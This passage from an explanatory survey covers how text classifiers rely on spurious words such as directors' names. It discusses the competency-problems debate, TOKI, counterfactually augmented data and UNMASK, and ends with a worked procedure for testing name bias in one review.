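A sentence that calls a government policy a "disastrous failure" is slanted, but a sentence reporting that critics use those words need not be. Wessel and Horych tested whether the classifier could tell the difference. It correctly labelled 82% of 50 slanted sentences and 92% of 50 neutral ones. When they quoted the slanted statements inside neutral sentences, it correctly labelled only 48% of the resulting sentences as unbiased. The figure was 98% when the quoted statements were neutral, so the quotation marks did not cause the errors.

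This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the LIME scores, although it comes from one model and 50 slanted quotations. Wessel and Horych acknowledge that quoting can also be slanted, for example if a reporter quotes only one side. The model's error resembles the one in the CheckList sentences about other people's opinions, where the models also responded to an emotive word regardless of whose view it expressed.

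### Does "amazing" count as evidence?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that even "amazing" is a spurious word in sentiment analysis. A competent reader knows that it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so would not judge a review by this word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input gives any information about the label. With two labels and words as the features, this means

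*P*(positive | *w*) = ½ for every word *w*

In real reviews, "amazing" clearly violates the condition that no single word should predict the label. Gardner and colleagues think the word's correlation with positive labels reflects how often people use it in praise, and is little help in judging whether a machine can understand language. They therefore want datasets without such correlations, so that a model has to combine words to find the label.

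They model how the correlations arise by imagining someone who collects examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws another. Among the examples with "amazing" that remain, the share that is positive is

*P*(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

The share is one half if *r* is 0, two thirds if *r* is 0.5, and 91% if *r* is 0.9. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to one half.

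To find words that violate the condition in an existing dataset, they use a standard statistical test. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p* of its occurrences have the positive label, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*)

In a dataset of sentence pairs with 28,000 different words, the researchers found a very large number of violations, even with a threshold made strict to account for testing so many words. The violations included "for", "to", "there" and "near". The models had also learned these weak associations. When given single words as input, a model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for words strongly associated with that label than for words with little association.

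The test shows that a word correlates with a label but not why. Suppose "amazing" occurs 400 times, 75% of them in positive reviews, and a director's name occurs 2,500 times, 60% of them in positive reviews. Both have a *z* of 10, although "amazing" expresses praise and the name only identifies a person.

Eisenstein replies that a word's correlation with the label and the label's sensitivity to a change in the word can each occur without the other, as in the earlier examples of "pizza" and "wasn't". Applying both criteria gives these results:

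| Word | Correlates with the label? | Can changing it reverse the sentiment? | Spurious for Gardner and colleagues? | Spurious for Eisenstein? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| name of a popular director | yes | usually not | yes | yes |
| "wasn't", equally common in praise and criticism | no | yes | no | no |

Eisenstein also shows how hard it would be to remove every correlation. In a simple model of reviews, a positive sentence is either plain praise ("was great"), with probability β₊, or denied criticism ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence is either plain criticism ("was disappointing"), with probability β₋, or denied praise ("wasn't great"). If half the sentences are positive, the share of sentences with a word of praise that are positive is

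β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

When 90% of the sentences of both kinds are plain, this share is 90%. Both probabilities must be one half for neither the words of praise nor "wasn't" to predict sentiment. Half of all favourable sentences would then have to be of the "wasn't disappointing" kind, far more than in any ordinary collection of reviews. Even in this balanced dataset, replacing "great" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of every sentence that contains "great".

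The same formula supports part of Gardner and colleagues' case. If the share of plain sentences falls from 90% to 60%, a word of praise marks a positive sentence only 60% of the time. A classifier that relied on these words alone would do much worse, even though their meanings had not changed. Eisenstein accepts this point but considers correlations with names and topics more fragile. It is much easier to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza than one that uses "amazing" as criticism.

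The two positions differ partly because they serve different aims. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on "amazing" is useful for anyone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately. They object to treating the resulting accuracy as proof that a model understands how language expresses sentiment. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for finding decision bias because it is based on how changing a word affects the label. But it does not identify suspicious words automatically. Eisenstein argues that spurious correlations cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

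### When a name is evidence and which words to protect

Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to measure how a word affects a text's correct label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the original. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would change that text's label to match the original text's.

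Suppose replacing "amazing" would change the correct label of 30 out of 100 positive reviews that contain it. The average probability of necessity is then 0.3. Many of these reviews contain other praise, which keeps them positive. If putting "amazing" into 100 negative reviews made 10 of them positive, the probability of sufficiency would be 0.1. For a director's name, both probabilities are normally close to zero. For "not", the probability of necessity can be high while the probability of sufficiency stays low.

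Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. Taken literally, this makes nearly every word at least slightly spurious, which is close to what Gardner and colleagues argue. Joshi and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict and suggest accepting words with a high probability of sufficiency. Measuring either probability requires people to judge how the edited texts should be labelled.

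Both probabilities depend on the sentence, so the title *Titanic* is evidence in the comparison described earlier but not in most reviews. One way to check whether a name is evidence is to replace it and see whether a reader would judge the reviewer's opinion differently.

The harder case is a name that is statistically informative but expresses nothing. Suppose that 80% of the reviews of a certain director's films are positive, and that positive and negative reviews are otherwise equally common. The wording of one lukewarm review suggests odds of 1 to 2 that it is positive, a probability of 33%. The name gives odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent for each label, the combined odds are

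(1/2) × (4/1) = 2/1

The name raises the probability to 67% and changes the label from negative to positive. Using the name makes the classifier more accurate, on average, for reviews of this director's films, but the decision is biased if the analyst treats names as protected.

Whether the director's name is legitimate evidence depends on what the label is meant to record. The director's record is relevant to guessing whether a reviewer liked a film, but not to identifying the opinion that the text expresses. Sentiment classification normally means the second task, and a film-maker who reads the results to learn what reviewers wrote would not want an earlier reputation mixed in. Measuring only accuracy on a dataset does not distinguish between the two tasks.

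*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that match this division between words. Invariance tests change something that an analyst believes should have no effect on the label. Sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse the label. Names usually belong in invariance tests and emotive words in sensitivity tests.

Protecting emotive words would make little sense. If "dreadful" were protected, every decision that this word alone tipped towards "negative" would count as biased, including correct ones. A decision is biased if it depends on a protected word at all, but depending on "dreadful" is a problem only when the classifier uses the word in the wrong way. It is harder to decide whether to protect some other words. "Oscar-winning" praises a film's reputation but not necessarily the film, and "violent" can be a complaint in one review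 and a recommendation in another. If an analyst protects such a word, some of the decisions that count as biased will probably be reasonable.

Remedies that suit names can also do harm when used on words that the task needs. Joshi and colleagues tried to erase two features from RoBERTa's internal vectors, again in the task with sentence pairs: a meaningless "!!" at the end of a sentence, and the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Erasing the "!!" hardly affected accuracy. Erasing the word overlap reduced it sharply, because the model has to identify which words the sentences share before it can detect how they differ. Erasing all trace of "not" from a sentiment classifier would probably also reduce its accuracy sharply.

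Balancing the training data is safer but also has limits. A model trained only on sentences with "!!" did about equally well on sentences without it, but a model trained only on pairs with high word overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. For negation, the training data would therefore need both balanced labels and enough examples of the constructions in which "not" changes the meaning.

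### Checking automatically whether highlighted words fit the label

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) begins with a negative Amazon review that a BERT classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence. LIME highlighted "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which relates to a negative opinion. Removing some of the irrelevant words changed the label to positive, although complaints such as "slow" and "rough patch" remained. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review made its label negative. So in this case LIME had identified words that could change the classifier's decisions.

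Checking highlights by hand takes too long for thousands of predictions, so the researchers developed a method called TOKI to do it automatically:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to find the highest-scoring words in training texts that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Group these words by meaning, using the similarity of their word vectors.
3. Compare each group with the name of the label, such as "negative", and accept the words in sufficiently similar groups as keywords.
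4. For a new prediction, count a highlighted word as related to the label if the most similar word from the first step is a keyword.
5. Call the prediction trustworthy if the related words have at least as high a total score as the unrelated ones.

For example, in a negative review, "slow" might score 0.25, "back" 0.30 and "the" 0.20. The two unrelated words would then total 0.50, more than the 0.25 for the related word "slow", so TOKI would classify the prediction as untrustworthy.

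The grouping is essential. Without it, a version that compared each highlighted word directly with the label's name was right in only 10% to 42% of cases when it used LIME, because it rejected most of the acceptable predictions.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on nearly 6,000 correct predictions that they had sorted into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones with the help of human judgements. They compared it with a simple rule that distrusts any prediction in which the classifier's confidence is below 90%. The third column below follows from the number of trustworthy predictions in each set:

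| Predictions | TOKI's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | Untrustworthy predictions that TOKI found | Untrustworthy predictions that the confidence rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts (358) | 93.0% | 86.9% | 63.8% | 34.0% |
| Posts about mental health (1,945) | 87.8% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 73.2% |
| Hate speech (3,306) | 93.3% | 90.8% | 66.1% | 60.5% |
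| Six other datasets (245) | 92.2% | 92.2% | 73.7% | 10.5% |

TOKI's accuracy is high partly because few predictions were untrustworthy. On the last set, always answering "trustworthy" would have been just as accurate. The share of untrustworthy predictions found is more informative. TOKI found a larger share than the confidence rule on every set, though the last set contained only 19 such predictions. According to the paper's summary, TOKI's accuracy was 142% higher than the confidence rule's. This cannot be right, because the rule's accuracy was between 62% and 86%, and a 142% increase would put TOKI's above 100%.

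Confidence was a poor guide to whether the classifier had relied on sensible words, because a shortcut can also produce high confidence. Depending on the dataset, 6% to 29% of predictions made with at least 80% confidence were untrustworthy.

For about 90% of the test cases, Nguyen Tung and colleagues used texts in which annotators had already marked the relevant phrases, rather than asking people to judge the predictions. They called a prediction trustworthy if at least half of the highlighted words were in the marked phrases. The results therefore mostly measure whether TOKI matches people's judgments about which words look relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility, as distinct from faithfulness, so TOKI can label a prediction trustworthy because the highlighted words look sensible, even if they don't show what the classifier used.

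The method could still be useful for finding names that sway a classifier, since "Spielberg" has no obvious connection with "positive". It would miss a name whose vector happens to lie near words of praise. It could also flag legitimate uses of "not", which is not an emotive word but can change the meaning of a sentence.

TOKI cannot detect errors such as the one with "dreadful", because it examines only correct predictions and evaluates highlighted words one at a time. If the same network correctly labelled a review negative because it called a film "dreadful from start to finish", the highlighted word would fit the label and the prediction would pass. TOKI would not reveal that the network gives the same label to a review that calls a film "not nearly as dreadful as expected".

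## Editing the text to separate spurious words from sentiment evidence

Counterfactual edits are small rewrites that change one property of a text and keep the rest. Researchers can use them to test how the classifier responds to a different text, which they cannot learn by judging a highlighted word by its meaning.

### Two edits that pull the explanations apart

Suppose a classifier gives a positive label to "Spielberg's new film is gripping from start to finish". The label could come from the name or from "gripping". Two edits separate these explanations:

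| Edited sentence | If the classifier follows the sentiment | If it follows the name |
|---|---|---|
| This new film is gripping from start to finish | stays positive | may turn negative |
| Spielberg's new film is tedious from start to finish | turns negative | stays positive |

The first edit removes the suspected word and keeps the sentiment. A name swap is similar, but it replaces one name with another. The second edit reverses only the sentiment, so the editor doesn't need to know which word to suspect. If the predicted label doesn't change, something in the unedited text is keeping it the same.

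The second edit is informative only if the suspected word and the new sentiment point to different labels. Turning a negative review that mentions Spielberg into a positive one would tell us little, because we would expect a positive label under either explanation.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) scores models on small groups of such texts. A model passes a group only if it labels every text correctly. A classifier that calls both the gripping and the tedious film good labels half the texts correctly but fails the group.

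### People rewrite film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied the second edit to 2,500 IMDB reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment without making unnecessary changes. After checking the results, they kept 2,440 of the edited reviews.

The workers did much more than replace "good" with "bad". One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and a third changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers who edited the same review often changed different places. On average, both had changed only about a quarter of the places that at least one had changed.

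The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews, or both. The table shows accuracy on original test reviews first, then on edited ones. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight.

| Training reviews | SVM | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
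| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the edited ones. BERT lost only five points, possibly because its earlier training had exposed it to much more varied text.

Training on both the original and edited reviews helps because it balances the words that editors leave alone. Suppose "horror" occurs in 30 positive and 70 negative reviews. The editors reverse the sentiment but keep the genre, so their versions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews with the word. The combined data then has 100 of each, and "horror" no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues saw this happen to "horror" and "romantic" in a linear model. An actor's name would lose its predictive value in the same way if the editors never changed it.

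Low scores on edited reviews can have causes other than shortcuts. A linear model that relies on "fantastic" will misread "supposed to be fantastic" because it ignores the context, even though the word is relevant to sentiment. The editing also left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so some errors may be due to the workers' style.

The improvement carried over to unedited text. BERT trained on both original and edited reviews was more accurate than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews when tested on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

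### Estimating a word's effect from similar sentences

Editing by hand is expensive, so Wang and Culotta (2020) looked for sentences that already form natural pairs. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, they take a sentence that contains a word *w*, remove the word, and search for the most similar context among sentences without *w*. With +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, the estimated effect of the word is

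τ(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₛ − *y*ₛ*), summed over the *N* sentences *s* that contain *w*

where *s*\* is the best match for *s*. The method paired "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. It also paired "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair contributes 0. If eight of ten matches for "refreshing" had the opposite label and two had the same one, its effect would be 1.6.

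A poor match can make the estimate wrong, because the two sentences may differ in more than one word. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier that uses the estimated effect and the quality of the matches to identify spurious words. For film reviews, they trained it on 264 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine.

On words left out of its training, this classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained on words from Kindle book reviews instead, it did so 74% of the time. It correctly gave "spielberg" a high probability of being spurious and "refreshing" a lower one. Many of its errors involved words too rare to have good matches.

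Removing the words judged spurious improved performance by up to 20% on film review sentences where such a word pointed to the wrong label, such as negative sentences containing "spielberg". Performance fell by about 20% on sentences where the word pointed to the right label. There were more of these sentences, so overall performance declined.

The estimated effects describe the labels in a dataset, and a classifier trained on that data may or may not rely on the words. In a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), Wang and Culotta automatically generated edited versions of training texts. A standard classifier was 10% to 37% less accurate on texts edited by people. Adding the generated texts to its training data raised accuracy on the human-edited texts by 12% to 25%.

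### Why training on edited pairs can fail

The balancing that removes "horror" as a clue can also remove real evidence. If editors reverse every review's sentiment by exchanging "good" and "bad" but always leave "slow" in place, "slow" will occur equally often with both labels, and a model trained on the original and edited reviews will learn to ignore it.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) prove for a simple linear model that edits that change all the real evidence and nothing else lead the model to ignore spurious features. If the edits change only part of the real evidence, the model ignores the rest as well and can do worse than a model trained without edits.

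They tested the idea on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that people had edited. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The columns show accuracy on test pairs with different kinds of edit:

| Training pairs | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
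| Edited by replacing words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edited by inserting words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but lowered it on the other two shown here. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit without adding examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Workers often added a negation to make one sentence contradict the other, which tied words such as "not" even more closely to the contradiction label. On a test where negation words point to the wrong answer, the model trained on edited pairs scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for one trained on ordinary pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage in adding edited pairs rather than a similar amount of ordinary data for this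 task.

These results rule out edited pairs as a general solution, but the gains on film reviews still stand. A review's sentiment can be changed in many places, and the low agreement between Kaushik's workers suggests that their edits were varied. *CoBA* (2025) replaces minimal edits with more varied generated texts, and reports better results on tasks that include sentiment analysis.

### When a language model does the editing

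Language models can now write the edits. *iFlip* (2026), which refines each edit using feedback, compares several such methods on IMDB reviews. The difficulty is making sure an edit changes only what it should.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how sentiment affects reward models, which score the answers of language models. They also examined unwanted changes in texts that GPT-4o had rewritten to change their sentiment. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too. It could also leave some of the original sentiment in place. One reviewer had given a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst movie. The rewrite called it the best movie but kept the rating of 2.

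One solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose positive wording adds 2 points to a model's score compared with negative wording, and correcting typos adds 0.3. A negative review with typos scores −1. Rewriting it to be positive also corrects the typos, so the score rises to 1.3 and the effect of sentiment appears to be 2.3. Rewriting that version to be negative again gives −0.7, because the typos stay corrected. The two rewrites differ by 2.0, which is the correct effect of sentiment.

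The correction works if the side effects are the same in both directions and contribute to the score independently of the sentiment. It estimates an average over many texts, so anyone testing a single decision still has to read the edit.

### Testing proposed shortcuts with UNMASK

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search for shortcuts, combines a statistical test of the data with edits that test the model. GPT-4o first looks through 5,000 training texts in batches of 40 and proposes up to five patterns per batch, each written as a rule that a computer can run. One rule for IMDB is true if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". For the inference task, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

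The next stage keeps the rules that correlate with a label, as measured by the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label when the rule is true) / (odds of the label when it is false)

For example, suppose a rule is true of 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and false of 420 positive and 480 negative ones. The odds that a review is positive are 80/20 = 4 when the rule is true and 420/480 = 0.875 when it is false, so the odds ratio is about 4.6. A rule must have a ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test in two separate parts of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava then keep the ten rules that score best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

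A screening stage uses texts where the rule gives the wrong label. If the model labels 15% of negative reviews containing "superb" as positive, but only 5% of other negative reviews, it may be relying on the word. However, negative reviews containing "superb" may also contain more praise of other kinds, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

To test whether the pattern in a rule causes the classifier's prediction, GPT-4o edits texts so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. Code checks that the rule is false. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label by labelling the edited text without being given the expected answer. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A person reviewed 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern.

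The final measure is the shift in the probability of the label that goes with the pattern:

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

The formula above fits the paper's description and results. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the probability for the edited text from itself, which would always give zero. If the probability falls from 80% to 65%, Δ*p* is −15 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model uses a pattern if the average drop is more than three points and statistically significant.

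As mentioned earlier, BERT used nine of the ten patterns for the inference task and RoBERTa six. The table gives details for five of them, with the average shifts for BERT:

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Average shift | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
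| The second sentence contains a negation | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that the test did not show either model using. But its average shift for BERT was larger than that of some patterns that passed. The test used only 27 edited pairs, and the paper estimates that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It would therefore be fairer to say that the test did not show the models using the pattern than to say that they do not use it.

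The shifts are also hard to attribute to a single pattern. When a text matches several rules, GPT-4o removes all the matching patterns together, so each shift is an upper limit on one pattern's own effect. A rule's word list can also omit words with the same function. In the paper's example of a successful edit, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may" becomes "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot", which counts as removing the negation because "cannot" is not on the rule's list.

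### Retraining on the rules

The same rules can help correct a classifier. Each rule divides the training texts by label and by whether the rule holds for them, which makes four groups when there are two labels. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer on an equal number of texts from each group.

They tested this on a large collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The comments are divided into 16 groups by label and by which of eight identities they mention, such as Christian or Black, and the test measures accuracy on the worst group. Retraining BERT raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used groups labelled by hand had reached 70.1% on the worst group.

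Only part of the gain came from the editing tests. A simpler search for single words that correlate with toxicity, followed by UNMASK's statistical filter, reached 68.2% with the same retraining. Dropping the one rule that failed a stricter version of the editing test raised the result from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

On the inference task, retraining the last layer was no better than ordinary training. A different method raised BERT's score by 12.6 points on a test designed to expose shortcuts. It trains the classifier together with a small model given only the rules. The small model accounts for what the shortcuts can predict, leaving the classifier to learn the rest.

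### Why sentiment words appeared to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on IMDB and on SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels. All ten rules for each dataset were lists of sentiment words or phrases, such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible".

| Dataset | Average odds ratio | Rules tested with edits | Average shift | Rules the model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
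| SST-2 | 4.94 | 5 | −0.26 points | 0 |
| IMDB | 5.14 | 8 | −0.67 points | 0 |

The remaining rules applied to too few texts to test. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected that removing sentiment words would have no effect, because these words express what the label records. That explains why relying on the words would be legitimate, but not why removing them had no effect.

A more likely reason is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other wording supplied the evidence that the removed word had provided. Suppose a classifier adds 1.5 to a review's score for "superb" and 1.4 for "a joy to watch", and the review's total is 2.0. If the negative label scores 0, the softmax function described earlier gives the positive label a probability of 88%. Replacing "superb" with "a joy to watch" lowers that probability by only one percentage point, while deleting "superb" without a replacement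 lowers it by 26. Judging by the first edit alone, a reader could conclude that the classifier doesn't use "superb", although the word contributes most of the score.

Even a plain deletion can miss a word's influence when the other words are enough to determine the label. Mueller (2024) describes this general weakness of such tests in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Measuring the change in probability adds to the problem, because probabilities barely move when a classifier is almost certain. If a review's total is 5 instead of 2, deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 99.3% to 97.1%, a smaller drop than UNMASK's threshold of three points. Comparing the scores before the softmax step would show the full change of 1.5.

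Two other results from the same paper also suggest that models do not ignore such words. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" from comments lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are evidence of toxicity much as "terrible" is evidence of a negative opinion, so a word's relevance to the task cannot by itself explain why removing it barely changes the predicted probability. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB rules from BERT's internal vectors, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing directions is a much cruder change than removing a word, but the drop suggests that the classifier depends on the kind of information those words carry.

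BERT's sentiment predictions therefore hardly changed when the same opinion was worded differently, which is how a good classifier should behave. This result comes from a single training run of one type of model. None of the rules concerned names, so it doesn't show whether BERT relies on them.

Names are easier to test this way because an editor can usually remove one without having to reword the sentiment. An unchanged prediction is still inconclusive if another part of the name, or the film's title, has the same effect.

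### From a highlight to a verdict

The following procedure applies these tests to one review. Suppose a classifier labels "The new Spielberg film opens well, but the last hour drags and the ending feels false" as positive, though most readers would call it negative.

1. Decide which words to protect and which replacements to allow before running any tests. Here the analyst protects the director's name and allows the name of any other film director.
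2. Highlight the words with a method that has found planted shortcuts in the same type of model. Treat the result as a list of suspects. In this case, "Spielberg" and "well" score highest.
3. Ask a few readers to judge the review with another director's name. If their view of the reviewer's opinion stays the same, the name is not evidence here. "Well" is real praise, so it stays unprotected.
4. Replace the name with several others, including famous, little-known and invented ones, and run the classifier on each version. Also try a version without any name.
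5. Make a few harmless changes elsewhere, such as "latest" for "new", to see whether the decision is fragile in general.
6. Keep the name and make the criticism stronger. The review is already negative, so reversing its sentiment would make the name and the opinion point the same way.
7. If no single change reverses the label, change the protected words in combination.

The analyst should read every edit before running it, and keep the results even when they don't fit the suspicion. These invented results show how to interpret the tests:

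| Version | Probability of positive | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | positive |
| Another famous director | 59% | positive |
| A little-known director | 42% | negative |
| An invented name | 41% | negative |
| No name | 44% | negative |
| "Latest" instead of "new" | 63% | positive |
| "Is unbearable" instead of "drags", with Spielberg | 57% | positive |
| The same change, with the little-known director | 23% | negative |

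The decision is biased because changing only the director's name to another allowed name reverses the label. A single swap with another famous director would not have revealed this. The invented name gives almost the same result as the little-known one, so the result does not seem to depend on anything the classifier learned about the little-known director. The harmless change has little effect, which makes it less likely that just any small edit would have reversed the label. With Spielberg's name, the label stays positive even when the reviewer calls the last hour unbearable.

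Other results would call for a different verdict:

- If only the version without a name had changed the label, the decision would not be biased, because the first step allows only replacements.
- If "latest" had also reversed the label, the decision would still be biased, but there would be little reason to think that the name had a special role.
- If none of the names tried had reversed the label, the verdict would be "no bias found", which is weaker than "unbiased".

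This result applies only to this review. To find out how often the name affects the prediction, the analyst would repeat the fourth step on a random sample of reviews that mention Spielberg, including those the classifier labels correctly.
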